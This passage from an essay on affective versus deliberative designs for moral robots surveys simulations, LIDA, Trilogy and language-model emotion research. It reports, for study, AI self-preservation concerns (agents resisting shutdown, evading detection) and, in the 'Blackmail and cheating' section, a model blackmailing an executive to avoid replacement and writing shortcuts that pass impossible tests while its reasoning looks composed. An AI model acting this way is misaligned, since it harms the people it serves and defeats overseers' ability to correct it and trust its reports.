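The affective agent kept its Partner alive by overfeeding it. A home robot that shared its client's distress but could not identify the cause might similarly give the client too many painkillers. The full agent did better because it had both a motive to help and the information it needed.

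Yoshida and Man found the same difference in two larger environments. In a corridor of five positions, the Possessor had to fetch food from one end and carry it to the Partner at the other. In a two-dimensional field, both agents could move, eat and share. An agent whose energy fell too low could no longer move and needed its partner to feed it. Agents without coupling never learned to help in either environment.

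The field partly tests the argument from vulnerability, because either agent might one day need the other's help. This possibility alone did not lead the agents to help each other. But they were probably too short-sighted for the result to refute Christov-Moore and colleagues, who are concerned with agents that plan over long periods. Each agent had a 1 in 2,000 chance of an accident at each step. The agents discounted future rewards by 1% per step, so a reward 2,000 steps away counted for practically nothing.

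In *Prosociality by Coupling, Not Mere Observation*, Sanyal (2026) repeated the comparison with a small hand-built controller whose every step could be inspected. The controller plans ahead and scores each plan only by its own predicted internal state. In the one-step version, the Possessor starts with an energy of 0.55 and the Partner with 0.20, on a scale from 0 to 1. The Possessor passes the food once the weight on the Partner's shortfall exceeds about 0.91. A weight of 1 would count the Partner's shortfall equally with the Possessor's own.

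With a weight of 0.95, the Possessor's energy ended at 0.54 instead of 0.79, and the Partner's at 0.44 instead of 0.19. Passing the food redistributed energy without adding any, so the total was 0.98 either way. This may be why the weight had to be so high.

Sanyal then disabled parts of the controller. When he switched off the coupling or fed it the wrong energy value for the Partner, the helping stopped, though the planner and the available actions were unchanged. A sham intervention had no effect. These tests show that the coupling caused the helping in this controller. They provide less evidence about observation in general, as Sanyal acknowledges, because the Partner's state could not affect an uncoupled agent's score.

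### Can designers simply supply the ends?

The experiments give limited support to the first step of the sentimentalist argument, since information about hunger did not lead to helping without a motive to relieve it. But the designers supplied that motive. Yoshida and Man (2024) had already concluded that helping requires some motivation beyond each agent's own homeostasis in an earlier version of their study, *Empathic Coupling of Homeostatic States for Intrinsic Prosociality*.

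In their simulations the coupling is also hard to distinguish from an ordinary objective. Substituting the shared drive into the reward formula gives:

reward = β × (fall in own drive + 0.5 × fall in Partner's drive)

The Possessor receives half as much reward for relieving the Partner's need as for relieving its own by the same amount. A designer with no interest in emotion could use the same formula as a welfare function.

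Sanyal denies that his coupling is a relabelled social reward. The Partner's distress first changes the Possessor's internal variables for valence and arousal (roughly, how activated the agent is), and only then affects the score. This difference in mechanism is real, and it might matter in a larger agent, where the same variables could also redirect attention or affect learning. But none of Sanyal's conditions used a welfare term, so his results cannot show whether the longer route leads to better behaviour.

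Man and Damasio could reply that designers cannot program a response to every eventuality. That is fair, but a broad objective such as "keep the client well" also applies to situations nobody foresaw. They could also reply that ends from a designer are not the machine's own, but that argument seems to rule out human ends too. People did not choose the hunger and pain that evolution gave them, and we still regard the resulting ends as ours. Somebody also has to choose the soft robot's safe temperature and how much weight to give its partner's distress. Crable describes a plan to give an AI internal variables that represent its "health", which undesired actions would upset and good actions would stabilise, but someone would have to decide in advance which actions are good.

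Sentimentalists can fall back on a more modest claim, that an end belongs to an agent if it persists and shapes what the agent notices, learns and does. This is plausible, and it would allow a machine to have ends that a designer gave it. But the argument then shows only that an agent needs some standard of good and bad. A planner that consults a written objective only when it compares options has such a standard without an affective layer. The case for a separate affective layer therefore needs further support, such as an argument from speed.

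### Self-preservation against care

A robot that protects itself may harm someone else in the process. If a pan of water threatens its circuits, tipping the pan away from its body may be the best way to save itself, even if a child is on that side. In Yoshida and Man's coupled agents, the Possessor's drive counts twice as much as the Partner's.

In Sanyal's corridor, the burden on the Possessor rose sharply at the highest weight he tested, and a robot that gives too much away may be unable to help later. When he made living and moving harder to sustain, no weight led to a rescue within the time available. Sanyal attributes this failure to the demands of the environment, so it is weak evidence of selfishness.

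Shutdown raises a more serious conflict. Christov-Moore and colleagues concede that an agent motivated to persist might resist shutdown or correction. They reply that a powerful agent with no stake in the world may be more dangerous, and that vulnerable agents may accept correction more readily because they share our priorities. They also expect an agent that has experienced irreversible losses to be cautious about drastic actions. But they report no experiment on shutdown, and their theory gives the agent a reason to avoid it. Crable warns that threatening an AI with shutdown could encourage it to evade detection, and an agent with a drive to survive would have that incentive by design.

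Designers could reduce the conflict by making shutdown reversible and letting the agent learn that it always restarts. They could also leave out self-preservation and base the drive entirely on other people's needs. Neither Yoshida and Man nor Sanyal tested an agent like that. If it helped as reliably as the agents they did test, a vulnerable body would seem to add risk without contributing much to care.

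### Whose distress the robot can read

In the first simulations, the Possessor received the Partner's energy value directly. Yoshida and Man later replaced it with an outward expression, a set of five numbers that a fixed network generated from the agent's internal state. The Possessor learned to decode its own state from its own expressions, then used the same decoder on the Partner's.

In the corridor, pairs with a trained decoder survived for an average of about 2,150 steps with coupling alone and 2,600 to 2,800 with both coupling and observation. Pairs with observation alone survived about 350. When Yoshida and Man left the decoder untrained, pairs with both survived only about 1,100 to 1,200 steps, with wide variation between runs. The researchers could not fully explain why even these pairs survived much longer than pairs without coupling.

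The decoder worked because both agents produced expressions in exactly the same way. A robot and its client don't, so the robot cannot learn what pain looks like on a human face by monitoring its own battery level. Designers could train the decoder on people instead, but some people would still be harder to read than others. For example, a stroke may have weakened the client's facial muscles, or she may have a lifelong habit of hiding pain.

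Coupling could also bias the robot in the missed-dose case. The client is in the room and visibly upset at the thought of her daughter finding out. The daughter is at work, and the robot receives no signal from her. A robot that acted to reduce the distress it shared would tend to keep the secret, more because the client was present than because of what either woman was owed.

Supporters can reply that better information helps, as the full condition showed. The robot could use medical monitors, ask people how they are, and estimate how absent people would react. A deliberative machine needs such information too. Still, distress doesn't influence a coupled robot unless the robot detects it, whereas a rule about missed heart medicine protects even a patient who looks calm.

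### Emotion-like control without feeling

The simulated agents changed their behaviour, but there is no evidence that they felt anything. Man and Damasio's second rule, by contrast, assumes a robot with genuine feelings. In *Synthetic Emotions and Consciousness*, Borotschnig (2025) asks whether engineers can build emotion-like control while leaving out features that major theories associate with consciousness.

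His controller has two sources of affect. The first is the agent's unmet needs, which produce urgency and a positive or negative value. The second is memory. The agent stores each past episode as a type of situation with an emotional tag. When a similar situation comes up, it retrieves the tag and a leaning towards a general policy such as "approach" or "flee", but no details of what happened. After the near miss in the kitchen, a robot like this would have a hunch that it should keep hot pans away from the doorway but no memory of the child. The controller combines the two sources, selects a policy, turns it into a concrete action and stores the outcome.

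Borotschnig also imposes four constraints:

- The system has no shared workspace in which many different parts can reuse the same content.
- It has no representations of its own internal states.
- It does not join its episodes into a life story.
- Learning stays within each module.

He presents an architecture that satisfies all four constraints as proof that the combination is possible. He does not claim to prove that the system lacks consciousness, and he says that breaking a constraint would not show that a system is conscious. His constraints target access consciousness, roughly the availability of information for flexible use throughout a system. He leaves open whether there is anything it is like to be such a machine.

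If caring only has to guide behaviour, a designer can try to build it without first settling whether the machine has feelings. Someone who thinks caring must be felt will regard Borotschnig's controller as an imitation of caring. On either view, his controller responds to its own needs and memories, so a designer would have to add concern for others.

Borotschnig's constraints may also be hard to keep once the robot deliberates. A planner that draws on sight, memory and language at once seems to need something like a shared workspace. A robot that discounted its own alarm because the doorway only resembled a dangerous one would be representing its internal state. The constraints may become harder to keep as the affective and deliberative parts inform each other better.

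### The affect dilemma

Scheutz (2012), in *The Affect Dilemma for Artificial Agents*, argues that designers face a moral objection whatever they choose. Suppose a robot helps an elderly woman out of bed and she winces. If it shows no reaction, she may take that as indifference, as people often do. If it displays concern it does not have, she may form an emotional bond that the robot cannot return and could exploit. If its concern is genuine, the robot may be able to suffer.

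Scheutz thinks some of the objections are stronger than others. He expects that intelligent machines will arrive whether or not moralists approve, and that people will still expect sensitivity from them. He therefore recommends developing affective systems as the lesser evil. Like Briggs, he also thinks affect could help a machine that doesn't have time to plan fully.

Borotschnig's controller suggests an option between fake and genuine affect, in which a signal controls the robot but is not felt. This would remove the objection about suffering if we could verify that the robot feels nothing, but Borotschnig says we cannot easily do so. People could also still form one-sided attachments to the robot. Beavers and Slattery (2017), in *On the Moral Implications and Restrictions Surrounding Affective Computing*, observe that people will find it hard to remember that a machine with simulated affect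 does not actually have affective states.

Toning down the robot's expressions might reduce attachment only a little. MIT Media Lab's *What interacting with robots might reveal about human nature* reports that soldiers bonded with bomb-disposal robots and cared for them like pets, although the robots neither looked human nor acted autonomously. A home robot talks, remembers and helps its owner out of bed, so the owner is probably even more likely to become attached to it.

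*Situating Vulnerability* (2026) calls vulnerability "pathogenic" when an attempt to reduce harm creates it or makes it worse. A robot that comforts a lonely client could have this effect if she came to depend on it and saw less of her family. She might also tell the robot about a missed dose that she would never mention to a nurse, and then feel betrayed when it told her daughter.

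## The case for two layers: a fast alarm and slow deliberation

Besides the argument about ends, another argument for two layers concerns what happens when something urgent comes up while the agent is busy. The economist and computer scientist Herbert Simon made it in 1967, in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*.

Simon assumed that the mind is largely a serial processor, which works on one thing or a few things at a time. People have many goals, so they need a way to switch between them. Simon suggested that they stop working on a goal when they reach it, find something good enough, spend too long on it, or fail too often. These rules work only when the other goals can wait, because the processor won't consider an urgent need until it has finished or given up on its current task. Simon concluded that the system also needs an interrupt, a process that monitors for urgent needs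 in the background and can make the processor drop its task. He thought that emotion does much of the interrupting in people.

Suppose the home-care robot is planning its afternoon when the child runs into the kitchen. A background process that recognises a few dangerous patterns lets the planner ignore them until one occurs. Without it, the planner would have to check for a child in the doorway, smoke, a fall in the next room and a running tap before every step, which would leave little time for planning.

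A robot probably needs an interrupt too, although the argument looks weaker than it does for people because a robot can think about several things at once on separate processors. One processor could plan the afternoon while another tracks the child and a third works out what to say about the medicine. But all three share one set of wheels and the hands holding the pan, so one process must be able to take control of them from another.

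The interrupt may not have to be affective. An ordinary computer interrupts its current task when someone presses a key, even though a keystroke is neither good nor bad. Something like valence becomes useful when two interruptions arrive at once. If the doorbell rings just as the child appears, the robot needs a quick estimate of how much each matters. Simon was also writing about an organism's own needs, whereas a moral machine would need interrupts for other people's needs.

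### Sloman's levels and his alarm

Aaron Sloman, a philosopher who works on artificial intelligence, later included an interrupt of this kind in a fuller design. Wallach, Franklin and Allen, in *A Conceptual and Computational Model of Moral Decision Making*, adopt his division of control into three levels:

- At the reactive level, a situation triggers an action more or less directly, as in many insects. The connection can be very intricate, but a purely reactive agent never represents several possible actions and compares them before it acts.
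- At the deliberative level, the agent does compare actions in advance. It needs a short-term memory in which it can try out an action without performing it.
- At the self-monitoring level, which Sloman calls meta-management, the agent watches its own deliberation and can change how it goes about it.

In the home robot, steering along a wall could be reactive, while working out what to tell the daughter would be deliberative. Self-monitoring would let the robot detect that it had been weighing the same two answers for ten minutes. This might also have helped Winfield's robot, which lost time switching between two "humans" in danger.

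Sloman adds an alarm to these levels. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a driver cut off by another car, who often brakes and turns the wheel before becoming aware of the danger. An ordinary reaction can run alongside other activities, as when the driver makes small steering corrections while listening to the radio, but an alarm takes over from those activities. It has to be quick, so it matches patterns instead of reasoning about them, and it will sometimes be wrong.

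### How LIDA chooses an action

Wallach and colleagues apply these ideas to moral decisions with LIDA, a model of human cognition that Franklin's research group designed as a basis for software agents and robots. LIDA follows neuropsychologist Bernard Baars's global workspace theory, in which many specialised processes compete for attention and the winner's contents become available to all the others. Baars offers this as an account of what consciousness does, and Wallach and colleagues use "conscious" in this functional sense when they describe LIDA.

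A LIDA agent repeats a short cycle of sensing, attending and acting. If the home robot used LIDA, the cycle in which it noticed the child would go roughly like this:

1. **Perception.** Simple detectors pick out features of the scene, and a network of nodes recognises "child", "running" and "hot pan". Some nodes stand for feelings. A feeling node is always positive or always negative, and its activation measures how strong the feeling is at that moment. A node for something like fear might become active along with the others.
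2. **Building a model.** The active nodes enter a workspace, where they call up memories. A memory of last week's near miss may bring its own feelings with it. Small special-purpose programs, called codelets, assemble all this into a model of the situation.
3. **Competition for attention.** The model is usually too large to consider at once, so other codelets each put forward a part of it. Feelings strengthen whichever part they belong to, which helps "child running towards hot pan" to beat "onions turning brown".
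4. **Broadcast.** The winning part goes to every module in the system.
5. **Action selection.** Procedural memory holds templates for actions, each with a context, an action and an expected result. Templates whose contexts match the broadcast become candidates, and the agent picks one.
6. **Execution.** A further module turns the choice into movement.

Wallach and colleagues estimate that a cycle takes about 300 milliseconds in people. Because the cycles overlap, a person can complete five to ten a second. They cite neuroscientific evidence consistent with these figures but call none of it conclusive.

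Feelings can change the outcome at several points. Two robots might know the same actions, but only one has a strong negative feeling about children near pans because of a near miss. In that robot, the child wins the competition for attention while still in the hallway. In the other, the onions win, so the template for stopping never becomes a candidate and the robot goes on stirring. During action selection, a template gets extra activation if its context includes a feeling that is in the broadcast. During execution, feelings can change the speed or force of a movement, as when an angry person squeezes a soda can too hard. Stronger feelings also produce more learning, up to a point where they start to interfere with it.

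Feelings are the only source of motivation in LIDA, which Wallach and colleagues believe makes it unique among comprehensive models of this kind. If a designer removed the feelings, the agent would still have its rules and plans but no drive to act on them. LIDA is therefore closer to the view that affect is the foundation than the phrase "two layers" suggests.

Wallach and colleagues warn that relying on feelings in this way may lead to prejudice if negative feelings attach to people outside the agent's own group, so the agent needs some way to weaken those feelings. The researchers also leave open whether a number that represents a feeling, with no bodily basis, would influence the choice of an action as fully as the feeling does.

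### The alarm route

LIDA's alarm skips most of the cycle. The agent's perceptual memory contains learned alarm patterns. When the scene matches one of them, the signal bypasses the workspace and the broadcast and goes to procedural memory. The appropriate template then bypasses action selection and goes to the module that controls movement. Wallach and colleagues compare this with a fast neural pathway known as the "low road". The ordinary cycle continues in parallel, so the robot might already be slowing down before its model of the situation includes the child.

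Wallach and colleagues distinguish four ways of selecting an action and give a rough time for each in people:

| Way of selecting an action | Example from driving | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Alarm | Braking when a car cuts in | Under 50 milliseconds |
| Automatic habit | Small corrections to the steering | As fast as an ordinary cycle, or faster |
| Ordinary cycle | Turning left at a junction on the planned route | Five to ten selections a second |
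| Deliberation | Planning the route to the airport | Seconds, or much longer |

A child running at two metres a second covers 10 centimetres in 50 milliseconds and 60 centimetres in a 300-millisecond cycle. That difference could matter in a small kitchen. But the times in the table are estimates for people, and a robot's times would depend on its hardware and software.

The alarm is fast because it skips the workspace, which the robot needs to recall that the pan is empty today, and action selection, which it needs to compare stopping with turning aside. If the robot has learned to stop whenever a child comes close, it will stop even when stopping throws the water forward. The ordinary cycle might choose a better action a fraction of a second later. Wallach and colleagues do not explain what the movement module should do if that action conflicts with the alarm's.

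It is also unclear how much the alarm involves feelings. In LIDA, feelings mostly work by influencing attention and action selection, and the alarm bypasses both. LIDA's fastest route may therefore involve no feeling node, while feelings influence even its slowest decisions, so the popular picture of fast emotion and slow reason fits it poorly. The alarm could still count as affective in the functional sense, because it treats a pattern as dangerous and changes what the robot does.

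### Deliberation with a timer

Wallach and colleagues think that people make almost all their choices, including moral ones, in a single cycle, and that when people do deliberate, it is usually because a situation seems new. To model deliberation, LIDA uses a theory from the psychologist William James, in which proposals, objections and supporting reasons come to mind in turn. Wallach and colleagues give the example of a thirsty person who thinks of orange juice, objects that it is too sweet, considers a beer, objects that it is too early in the day, and then recalls that orange juice is more nutritious. When no further objection comes to mind, the person drinks the juice.

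In LIDA, proposers, objectors and supporters are codelets that compete for attention like any others. When a proposal wins, the agent starts a timer. An objection stops and resets the timer, and a supporting reason or a new proposal starts it again. If the timer runs out, the agent will very probably act on the current proposal, unless a crisis intervenes.

Moral rules enter this process through memory. Wallach and colleagues imagine an employee tempted to copy the office's Photoshop software onto a home computer. The employee already associates copying with stealing, so the idea calls up the rule "thou shalt not steal". An objector can then bring to mind that copying would be stealing, and a supporter can appeal to a rule in the same way.

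An agent like this could argue with itself indefinitely. The design includes three safeguards:

- Each proposer, objector and supporter gets weaker every time it wins the agent's attention.
- Each time the timer restarts, it runs for slightly less time. Wallach and colleagues call this impatience, which was also one of Simon's reasons for dropping a goal.
- A self-monitoring process would eventually notice that the deliberation had gone on too long and simply choose an option. When they wrote, nobody had implemented this process.

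If there is a deadline, another codelet becomes more active as it approaches and shortens the timer further.

Now suppose the client has just asked the robot to hide the missed dose from her daughter, who will phone in an hour. The robot recognises the request for secrecy and the client's distress, which activates a negative feeling. It has no ready response, so it deliberates. With invented timer settings, the deliberation might go like this:

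| What wins the robot's attention | Timer |
|---|---|
| Proposal: promise to keep the secret, which would calm the client | Starts at 10 seconds |
| Objection: the robot would have to lie if the daughter asked | Stops and resets |
| Proposal: tell the daughter when she phones | Starts at 8 seconds |
| Objection: the client has not agreed to that | Stops and resets |
| Support: missing a dose might be dangerous | Starts at 6 seconds |
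| Objection: the robot doesn't know whether it is | Stops and resets |
| Proposal: look up the risk first, and tell the client that the robot won't lie if her daughter asks | Starts at 5 seconds and runs out |

The robot then looks up the risk and talks to the client. As it acts, it creates a codelet that compares the result with what the robot expected. If the client responds by never mentioning her medicine again, this mismatch will get the robot's attention and make it less likely to handle a similar request the same way.

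This is a sensible outcome, but I chose the entries in the table to produce it. A proposal in LIDA can also win by outlasting the objections to it. If the client's distress made the first proposal very strong, and the robot had rarely used its rule against lying, the objection would fade and the robot would promise to keep the secret without having answered it. With a two-second timer, the robot might also have made the promise before any objection came up.

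Wallach and colleagues accept much of this. They call LIDA morally neutral and say that a LIDA agent may well act on strong impulses without considering other people's needs. They also think that strong rules will outlast weak proposals and force the agent to look for a more creative one, as happened in the table. But then the quality of the decision depends on the strengths the rules and feelings have acquired, and deliberation does little to correct them if they are wrong.

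The procedure is also a limited kind of deliberation, because it accepts the first proposal that survives. Wallach and colleagues illustrate a fuller kind with an architect who must fit a house onto a wooded plot while saving as many trees as possible. The architect imagines different arrangements of the rooms and judges each by practical, aesthetic and moral criteria. LIDA would do this in its workspace over many cycles. They leave open whether the method would work for very complicated scenarios.

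### How slow decisions become fast ones

LIDA's design has the advantage that the results of deliberation can become quick responses. If the agent often applies a rule in similar situations, it may form a node for the specific case, such as "don't copy software without a licence". Over time this node acquires links to negative feelings. When the agent is tempted to copy software again, the node becomes active during perception and prevents the proposal to copy it from forming.

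The home robot might learn in this way not to promise secrecy about medicine. It would refuse immediately, but the refusal would be based on earlier reasoning. This resembles the compiled rules that supporters of deliberation favour, except that the robot compiles the rules from its own experience.

Bad decisions can become automatic in the same way. Suppose distressed clients asked the robot to keep secrets, and it gave in a few times without anything going visibly wrong. It could start agreeing out of habit, without deliberating, because such requests would no longer seem new. A designer would therefore want the robot to review its habits from time to time, which requires self-monitoring.

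### White's alternative: open and closed modes

White (2010), in *Understanding and Augmenting Human Morality*, proposes a model with an affective and a rational level in which affect is not an alarm. He calls it ACTWith, for "As-if Coming To Terms With". At the affective level, the agent feels out a situation as if it were in it. At the rational level, it comes to terms with the situation by defining what is going on. Each level can be open or closed to someone else's situation, which produces four modes:

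| Affective level | Rational level | What the agent is like if it stays in this mode |
|---|---|---|
| Open | Closed | Sympathetic, but understands others only in its own terms |
| Open | Open | A saint |
| Closed | Open | Curious about why others are in trouble, but cold |
| Closed | Closed | A psychopath |

A healthy conscience moves between modes. White describes someone who passes a sick, freezing man sitting over a steaming manhole cover. The passer-by may have to overcome disgust before he can feel anything of what the man feels, and if he closes in disgust at the start, he walks past. Otherwise, he tries to understand the situation as the man sees it, fits this into what he already knew, and finally closes both levels to act, perhaps by giving the man some money.

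In the missed-dose case, a robot that was open only at the affective level might share the client's distress and assume that she feared an argument with her daughter, when she actually feared a move to a care home. LIDA could make the same mistake, because it had no model of other people's beliefs when Wallach and colleagues wrote about it. ACTWith is useful for describing such failures, but it is much less specific than LIDA. White deliberately leaves the implementation open and offers the model as a guide for artificial agents "as future technology permits".

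### What researchers have built

LIDA grew out of IDA, a working program that found new postings for US sailors at the end of a tour of duty. When Wallach and colleagues published their account, Franklin's group had implemented only parts of LIDA. The group had designed most of the rest, but had postponed language and had not yet designed the mechanism for learning what to attend to. Someone would also have to design codelets that respond to morally relevant information, such as the expression on a person's face. Wallach and colleagues say that the only way to determine whether a complete LIDA would have the competence a moral agent needs is to build and test one.

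Madl and Franklin later used LIDA for a simulated care agent, one of nine implementations surveyed in *How suited are cognitive architectures for implementing moral reasoning?* (Hajdas, 2025). The agent feeds patients, and if it hears another patient call during a meal, it must decide whether to finish the meal first, depending on whether the call is urgent. Madl and Franklin limited the agent's ethics to simple constraints because they thought fuller ethical theories were too difficult to implement. They reported no specific method of evaluation. They also left completing LIDA's deliberative decision-making to future work, so their agent does not test the process I applied to the missed dose.

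The other systems in the survey are similarly small. One robot photographs people to enforce social distancing but refuses to do so in a bathroom. Another agent must keep carrying a green key and resist picking up a yellow one, which its designers defined as immoral. Each of the nine studies used a different architecture, and Hajdas found no shared benchmark. Of the six studies that aimed to build moral agents, only one tested its agent on people, with 64 participants. Hajdas wrote the survey alone as a bachelor's thesis in ten weeks and did not check the researchers' claims independently. He also excluded systems that use neural networks, so the survey covers only one tradition of machine ethics.

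Bretz and Sun built two models of how people judge trolley problems, in which someone can kill one person to save several. In one model, quick emotional responses conflict with slower calculations of the consequences. This model reproduced some of the human judgements but failed on impersonal dilemmas. The other has no strict division between emotion and reason, and a person's motives influence both quick and explicit thinking. It reproduced all the main patterns. These results give some support to LIDA's choice to let feelings influence deliberation, at least as a model of people, but they don't show that a robot designed this way would behave better.

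### The Trilogy experiments

In a doctoral project at Bangor University, Headleand (2016) compared simulated characters with and without an affective part. *Simulating Ethical Behaviour in Virtual Characters* describes an architecture called Trilogy, which runs affective, "cognitive" and "conative" processes in parallel. The conative part contains basic drives, such as moving towards a goal or away from danger.

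Each character has three internal levels, which Headleand names after serotonin, dopamine and adrenaline. They rise as the character gets closer to its group, its goal or a danger respectively. Each level follows the same formula:

level = max(0, 1 − *d*/*v*)

Here *d* is the distance to the thing in question and *v* is how far the character can see. The three levels define a point in a three-dimensional space that also contains eight basic emotions, and the emotion nearest that point becomes the character's current one.

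The emotion gradually changes the weights of three ethical modules. The egoist module strengthens the drives to reach goals and flee from danger. The altruist module weakens both and strengthens the drive to help. The utilitarian module makes the character help others only if the group is doing badly on average and the character is doing well. Each module's influence is its weight divided by the sum of the weights.

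Headleand illustrates the idea with a parent near a burning building with a child trapped inside. The fire distresses the parent, who becomes selfish and runs away. Once far enough away, the parent calms down, compassion takes over, and the parent goes back in. The fire is distressing again, but because the weights on selfishness and compassion change slowly, the parent may have time to rescue the child before selfishness takes over. If a fast signal changed these priorities instantly, the parent might keep running back and forth outside the building.

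In the first experiment, 51 people watched six videos of egoist, altruist and utilitarian characters, with and without the affective part, and tried to identify each character's ethics. Affect made little difference to their accuracy, which was 64.7% without it and 66% with it, compared with about 33% for guessing. But they rated the characters' behaviour about 17% more believable on average with affect, on a scale from 1 to 5.

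Another experiment, with 78 people, added characters that had no ethical motivation and just moved as a flock. For every type of character, more than half of the participants picked the right description out of four. But 26 participants mistook the egoists for the unmotivated characters, and some objected that looking after oneself isn't ethical.

Neither experiment tested whether the characters did the right thing. Headleand designed the characters for films and games. Trilogy combines techniques that he describes as reactive, and even the "cognitive" modules adjust drives in response to the current scene, so the characters probably do not deliberate in Sloman's sense.

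The ratings may even favour the wrong behaviour, since a designer who used them to choose a rescue robot would pick an egoist. In the second experiment, 39 people ranked the egoists as the most believable characters and 12 chose the altruists. A participant in the first experiment found the altruists unrealistic because they "didn't protect themselves".

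## The case for one learned system, and the evidence from language models

The designers of LIDA and Trilogy built the affective part of each system by hand. Supporters of using a single learned system think this may be unnecessary. A network that learns to act well has to learn which features of a situation matter and how much, which is already a kind of evaluation. The network can use it at every stage, from recognising a scene to weighing two arguments. A separate affective layer would then either repeat the network's evaluations or conflict with them.

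If the home-care robot worked this way, one large network would recognise the child in the doorway, treat the scene as dangerous, and work out what to tell the daughter about the missed dose. Nobody would have programmed a separate alarm, or a rule for when the alarm overrides the robot's reasoning. The robot's caution about children and hot water would come from the same training as its knowledge of kitchens.

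### Railton's account of intuition

The philosopher Peter Railton developed a version of this view for people. The title of his 2014 paper, *The Affective Dog and Its Rational Tale*, answers an article by the psychologist Jonathan Haidt, who held that people mostly judge by gut reaction and look for reasons afterwards. Railton accepts that the gut reaction often comes first, but he argues that it can be well informed and can respond to reasons, just as slow reasoning can.

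His argument depends on how people and other animals learn through affect. They form expectations about how good or bad an outcome will be and how likely it is, then adjust those expectations when the outcome is better or worse than expected. Over many experiences, they develop a detailed sense of the values and risks around them, which also helps them evaluate possibilities they have only imagined. Affect of this kind is more flexible than a cached value, which an agent simply looks up.

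An experienced nurse, for example, may feel uneasy about a patient before she can say why. Her unease may reflect a slight change in his breathing, of a kind that preceded trouble in earlier patients. If so, she has a good reason to call the doctor, although she did not reason her way to it.

Railton applies this to one of Haidt's best-known cases, in which an adult brother and sister sleep together once, in secret, and come to no harm. Most people condemn this but struggle to explain why, because the story rules out the harms they mention. Railton replies that the siblings took a serious risk with their relationship, and that a good outcome does not show the risk was acceptable. Two people who play Russian roulette and survive have still done something foolish. People who condemn the siblings may therefore be responding to a sound estimate of risk that they cannot easily put into words.

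This account weakens the contrast between fast emotion and slow reason, but it implies that intuitions are only as good as the experience behind them. If the home robot kept secrets from the daughter and she never found out, she would give it no feedback, and more such experience would only make it more confident that secrecy is harmless.

### How Anthropic found emotion vectors

On Railton's account, learned evaluation could do this work, and language models are a place to look for it. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Developers then train it further, usually to play the part of a helpful assistant. They don't build in an emotional component, yet these models often write as if they were pleased, worried or sorry.

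Anthropic's *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026) examines the internal workings of its language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic expects a text predictor to need some grasp of emotion, because an angry customer writes differently from a satisfied one. It compares the model to a method actor, whose beliefs about a character's emotions affect the performance.

The company's researchers listed 171 words for emotions, from "happy" and "afraid" to "brooding" and "proud", and had the model write short stories about characters who experience each one. They fed the stories back through the model and recorded its internal activity, which at any point is a long list of numbers. Williams (2026), in *Do bots feel bad?*, gives the calculation that followed:

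emotion vector = average activity for one emotion's stories − average activity for the other emotions' stories

The result is a vector, a direction in the model's activity. Researchers can measure how strongly the activity points that way, or "steer" the model by adding the vector to its activity while it runs. The direction along which the 171 vectors differ most correlates with people's ratings of how pleasant each emotion is (0.81, where 1 would be a perfect correlation).

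Vectors extracted from emotional stories might only detect emotional words. To check this, the researchers wrote prompts in which a user reports taking Tylenol, a painkiller, and asks for advice, and they varied only the dose. As the dose rose to life-threatening levels, the "afraid" vector became more active just before the model's reply, and the "calm" vector became less active.

This is some of the best evidence for the one-system view. A large number is not frightening in itself, so the signal must depend on what the model has learned about the drug. The signal also appeared before the model began its reply. A separate alarm for overdoses would need its own store of medical knowledge or access to the model's. If the home robot ran on a network like this, a missed heart drug might produce a stronger signal than a missed vitamin, even if neither had its own rule.

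The researchers then tested whether the vectors affect what the model prefers. They offered it pairs from a list of 64 activities, from being trusted with something important to helping defraud elderly people. The model tended to prefer activities that activated the vectors for pleasant emotions. When the researchers strengthened one of these vectors while the model processed an option, the model became more likely to prefer that option. The vectors therefore influenced the comparison, much as feelings in LIDA influence the choice of an action, but the model had learned this connection in training.

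### Blackmail and cheating

The same study shows how a learned evaluation can lead a model to act wrongly. In one test, the model plays an email assistant at a fictional company. It learns from emails that another system is about to replace it and that the executive in charge of the replacement is having an affair. It can blackmail him to avoid being replaced. An early snapshot of Sonnet 4.5 used blackmail in 22% of runs across a set of such scenarios. Anthropic says the released model rarely does.

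Steering changed the snapshot's behaviour as follows:

| Change to the model's activity | Effect on blackmail |
|---|---|
| Strengthen "desperate" | More |
| Strengthen "calm" | Less |
| Weaken "nervous" | More |
| Strengthen "anger" moderately | More |
| Strengthen "anger" a great deal | The model tells the whole company about the affair and loses its leverage |
| Strengthen "happy" or "sad" | Less |

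Goldenberg and Gross (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, report that the blackmail rate reached 72% when the researchers steered the model towards desperation and away from calm, and fell to 0% when they steered it the other way. The last row of the table comes from Williams, who takes it as a sign that valence alone does not explain the effect. Happiness and sadness have opposite valence, but both reduced blackmail.

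Weakening the "nervous" signal made the model more willing to do harm, so its effect resembles the restraint supporters of affect hope for. The result for "desperate" is closer to the human errors that supporters of deliberation want to keep out. Both signals came from the same training, so a designer who relies on one learned system cannot assume it will acquire only useful ones.

In another test, the model had to write programs that met impossible requirements. One task was to add up a list of numbers within a time limit that no legitimate solution could meet. The test lists all had a mathematical property in common, and the model used it to write a shortcut that passed the tests but would fail on other lists. The "desperate" vector became more active after each failed attempt, peaked when the model considered cheating, and subsided once the tests passed. Steering towards "desperate" increased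 cheating, and steering towards "calm" reduced it.

When the researchers weakened "calm", the model cheated more often, with outbursts in capital letters. Strengthening "desperate" increased cheating just as much, but in some cases the model's written reasoning looked composed and methodical. Someone who read only that reasoning could not have detected the signal that was pushing the model towards cheating.

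This weakens one argument for deliberation without affect, which is that its mistakes are easier to trace. The argument holds for Arkin's governor, because an engineer can read the constraints it acts on, but not for a language model that writes out its reasons, because the text may leave out something that influenced the choice. A home robot could give a sensible explanation for hiding the missed dose when the main influence was a learned response to its client's distress.

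Anthropic suggests monitoring the vectors, so that a spike in the desperation vector would prompt extra checks on what the model does next. It also warns against training models to hide emotional expressions, because this might leave the signals in place and teach the models to conceal them. Monitoring is a partial concession to the two-layer view, since it adds a fast check that can trigger slower scrutiny. But the signal being checked would still come from the learned network.

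### Replications in other models

The original researchers did not release their code, so van der Ben, Baur and colleagues (2026), in *Where Do Models Find Happiness?*, rebuilt the method from the published description. They applied it to two much smaller models whose internals anyone can inspect, Apertus-8B and Gemma-4-E4B. The main direction again correlated with human ratings of pleasantness, with peaks of 0.76 and 0.83. The correlation with arousal was weaker and depended heavily on which model had written the stories.

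A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and the valence pattern appeared at different depths in the two models. In Apertus, it was nearly absent from the first half of the stack and then emerged quickly. In Gemma, it was strong early on and faded around the middle. Even within one model, the direction that best matched valence changed from layer to layer. This fits better with evaluation being spread through a network than with training creating a distinct affective module. But van der Ben and colleagues did not steer the models, so they can't say whether either one uses the pattern.

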